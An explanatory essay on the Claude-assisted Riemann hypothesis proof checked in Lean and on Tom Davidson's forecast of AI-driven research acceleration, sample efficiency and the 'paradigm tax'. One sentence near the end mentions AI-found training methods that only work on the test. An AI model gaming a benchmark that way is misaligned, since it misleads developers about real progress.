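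Using Lean to check a language model's work is not circular, because Lean's kernel is conventional software that follows fixed rules and has little in common with a language model, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. A bug in one version of the kernel is also unlikely to appear in another version written in a different programming language.

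*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three parts. The hard part puts an upper limit on a weighted sum over primes throughout certain long ranges of numbers. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would eventually push the sum over this limit, so no such zero can exist. The zeros are symmetrical about the 1/2 line, so none can have a real part below 1/2 either. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a central idea behind the limit is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but can't be large. In the simplest case, a positive whole number can't be both divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000.

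Computers have checked the proof much more thoroughly than people have understood it. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, cut it to about 76,000 lines within five days, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide for mathematicians, but it depends on thirteen statements it doesn't prove. Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) gives a short derivation but leaves out the key arithmetic bound. Root.cz reports that nobody had substantiated a serious error by the start of December.

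### What Alpöge and the literature supplied

Alpöge had prepared for this problem for years. After graduating from Harvard in 2014, he told a Turkish broadcaster that solving it was his dream, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed its human guide's expertise.

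*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces part of Alpöge's announcement, which describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge says he led the way to combining two ideas from a simplified version of the problem and found the right setting for them in the real one. Claude then took the lead and suggested handling primes up to X by chaining about √X theta lifts, which build one highly symmetric function out of another. For primes up to a million, that means about a thousand lifts in a row. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI published a related result, to 16 November.

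The argument also relies heavily on earlier work. Alpöge says it descends from one Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for a related problem, and Rubinstein is compiling a list of the published results it uses. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing power the search took.

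OpenAI's October release is harder to assess. It contained about 700 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. The company named no human authors. A spokesperson told Quanta Magazine that one such paper was the work of everyone at OpenAI, which makes it unclear how much any of them contributed to the mathematics. We know a little more about the model's earlier disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers observed that the disproof used some highly non-trivial mathematics by people, though he didn't think any person should get credit for the solution.

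### Why a new proof isn't recall

Claude can't have recalled the proof, because it didn't exist yet. Claude might have seen a draft of a rival proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared with other mathematicians months earlier, but Mowshowitz describes Masullo's approach as distinct, and Masullo says the 940-page draft still has many problems. Loose imitation wouldn't have been enough either, because the kernel would have rejected a proof with even one false step.

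Even if Claude only combined existing parts, people do most mathematics that way too. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao had said in March that the problem would probably need either a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Finding such a connection is well beyond what people usually mean by recall.

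The proof is much weaker evidence about sample efficiency. Claude had probably trained on far more mathematics than anyone could read in a lifetime, while Alpöge became an expert after studying a small fraction of that. Even if a model finds the right argument for a step only once in 10,000 tries, it can keep trying, because Lean's kernel rejects the failures without taking up any mathematician's time. Such a search can succeed without the model learning any faster from examples.

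But Claude must have learned something during the session. Alpöge says one of the two ideas he started from was new, so Claude had to work with an idea that its training text can hardly have covered. Nobody has reported how much explanation Claude needed.

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Understanding AI, by contrast, raises the possibility that models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Both could be right, because nobody can test wedding plans by holding the same wedding thousands of times and keeping the best one.

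### Davidson's argument

In his September 2026 analysis of data shortages for Forethought, Tom Davidson argued that AI might overcome its own slow learning if AI research is testable enough. He agrees with the learning account about today's systems, but he thinks AI research is the only domain developers need to teach a data-hungry system thoroughly.

He expects three phases. In the first, developers keep scaling today's methods until an AI company would make as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. He admits this could take a while, because practice on one task carries over poorly to others and developers may have to build training material for most parts of a researcher's job. He mainly analyzes what happens afterwards.

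In the next phase, which Davidson calls a software intelligence explosion, AI systems inside a data centre improve AI software, and each improvement helps them find the next one sooner. He expects them to discover a learning method at least as sample-efficient as a person's. Human learning shows that such efficiency is possible, and the method could come from better training, better learning within a session, synthetic data or a new design.

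AI would then learn the jobs in the rest of the economy. Davidson suggests that 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and wear cameras, which would yield about 300 years of experience in four months. Skills specific to one role would take longer to learn, because the AI would have to shadow the person who does the job. Firms may refuse to share their data, but he thinks competition would eventually push them to do so. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year.

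Learning a domain from scratch takes some number of examples, n. AI companies now accept a large n and pay for the examples, but Davidson wants AI to reduce n. If n fell from 100,000 to 1,000, learning a thousand domains with no transfer between them would take a million examples instead of 100 million. Without that change, recordings of a thousand people working for four months would be of little use, because they would total only about 640,000 hours, a small fraction of the time Waymo's cars have spent driving.

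### AlphaZero and EfficientZero

Davidson's key premise is that trained networks generalise badly but learning methods generalise well. A learning method that AI discovers by practising on digital tasks should therefore also work in hospitals and factories. His main example is AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017.

AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and at first plays at random. For each position, its network estimates who will win and which moves look promising. A search then examines several hundred continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. Training adjusts the network towards the moves the search rated highest and towards the game's result, and the improved network guides the next search. DeepMind used this method for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, but trained a separate network for each.

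The method clearly carried over from game to game, but it learned slowly in each one. AlphaZero's chess network trained on about 44 million games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. All three games also have exact rules, a definite winner and a perfect simulator. AlphaZero therefore supports half of Davidson's argument, which requires a method that carries over to new fields and stays efficient in them.

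EfficientZero, described in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Weirui Ye and colleagues, 2021), is better evidence for the other half. It isn't told the rules. It learns from the screen and the score to predict what each button press will lead to, then searches through these predictions much as AlphaZero searches through sequences of legal moves. After about two hours of real play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was slightly above that of a human tester. DQN, an earlier DeepMind program, needed about 500 times as much play to do comparably well.

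Dwarkesh Patel notes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that whether this counts as human-level sample efficiency depends on whether one includes the simulated play. For Davidson's purposes, only the real play matters, because simulated play uses computing power but no real-world data. The method's efficiency also carried over to some simulated robot-control tasks. But each Atari game needed a new network, and games give quick, unambiguous scores that few jobs provide.

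Davidson also points out that human learning works for string theory, even though evolution shaped it for life on the savanna. This is less impressive than it sounds, because people invented string theory and every modern occupation, and they invented things that people can learn. A learning method that AI finds by practising on code will have to handle work that nobody designed to suit it.

His plan does include a reasonable safeguard. Developers would look for a method using some digital tasks, then test it on very different ones, such as *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software and government computer systems, and finally on a few real jobs. If the method stayed efficient in all these tests, one could be fairly confident that it would be efficient on other work too.

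### The paradigm tax

Earlier forecasts of rapid AI progress, including Davidson's own, left out an obstacle he calls the "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, it will have only its own write-up to learn from, and a slow learner can't master a technique from a few papers. AI might therefore equal human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on the ones it has just invented.

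AI can pay the tax by writing its own tutorials and practice tasks, though models often learn less from synthetic text than from text by people. Davidson expects this to slow progress without stopping it from speeding up. Suppose that three successive breakthroughs would take 12, 6 and 3 months without the tax:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
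| Every step takes 50 percent longer | 18 months | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| The tax grows at each step | 18 months | 18 months | 18 months |

Davidson assumes something like the middle row, because no body of human writing exists about a new technique when it first appears. He also argues that a good enough learning method would eventually remove the tax. But the tax might grow if each breakthrough takes AI further from what people have written about, and in the bottom row it cancels the acceleration. He gives no measurements to show which row is right.

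He sees a similar problem with data quality. Developers now improve it largely by paying experts or copying software that experts built, and neither method works once AI is better than the experts. AI would then have to set itself harder problems and think longer about them, which is possible but more expensive.

The aftermath of Alpöge's proof offers a small test of how well AI systems handle mathematics outside their training data. Claude helped shorten the argument within days, when people had written almost nothing about it. On 29 November, Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced an extension to further families of functions, according to Root.cz. It relies on three outside results that checkers still have to match with the published theorems. The systems seem to have had little difficulty with the new material, but mathematics gives them 17 million lines of Lean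 to learn from and a kernel that catches every misunderstanding. They would have neither when working on a new way of training networks.

Davidson's forecast faces another obstacle, which he discusses only briefly. Some improvements to AI software pay off only with more computing power, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without much more of it. He grants that this could "very plausibly" block the explosion, but sets it aside because it is a shortage of computing power rather than data. It is still an obstacle to his forecast, because the MIT group that studied the past decade's efficiency gains in pretraining attributed most of them to improvements of this kind.

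### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic and OpenAI both report rapid progress in automating their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

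Even if the 26 percent is accurate, it is far from Davidson's starting point. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would finish only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real effect could be larger, because cheap research labour also lets a company run projects it would otherwise have skipped, or smaller, if the supervision takes a lot of time.

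In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. By this it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in the same month that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, rather than an intern, by March 2028.

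An outside test was less encouraging. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. The test covered only two papers, the authors may have preferred their own answers, and stronger models have come out since. But because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have looked up the findings.

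The difference from mathematics is roughly what Yudkowsky's remark would suggest. A program either runs or fails, so agents can practise engineering as they practise proofs. No equivalent of Lean can check whether an experiment was worth doing or whether the agent has interpreted its result correctly. Davidson himself lists good research taste among the skills for which developers have little data.

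### Whether AI has made training more data-efficient

There is no clear public example so far of an AI system inventing a training method that needs much less data. OpenAI gives its models some of the credit for the recent fall in its pretraining loss, but a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that newer models learn more from the same text. People led the work on repetition, regularisation and ensembling, and designed EfficientZero. The Illinois model that edited its own weights raised its test scores but didn't become a faster learner. Davidson himself finds it unclear how much, if at all, the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved.

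However, AI should be fairly well suited to searching for such a method. An agent can train a small model on a fixed 10 million words, as entrants to the BabyLM Challenge do, then score it automatically and try again thousands of times. Developers would have to guard against methods that only work on the test, and a gain in small models might disappear in large ones, which they could only discover through an expensive training run. But this part of AI research requires less research judgment than most, so if agents can't make progress on it, the middle phase of Davidson's argument becomes doubtful.
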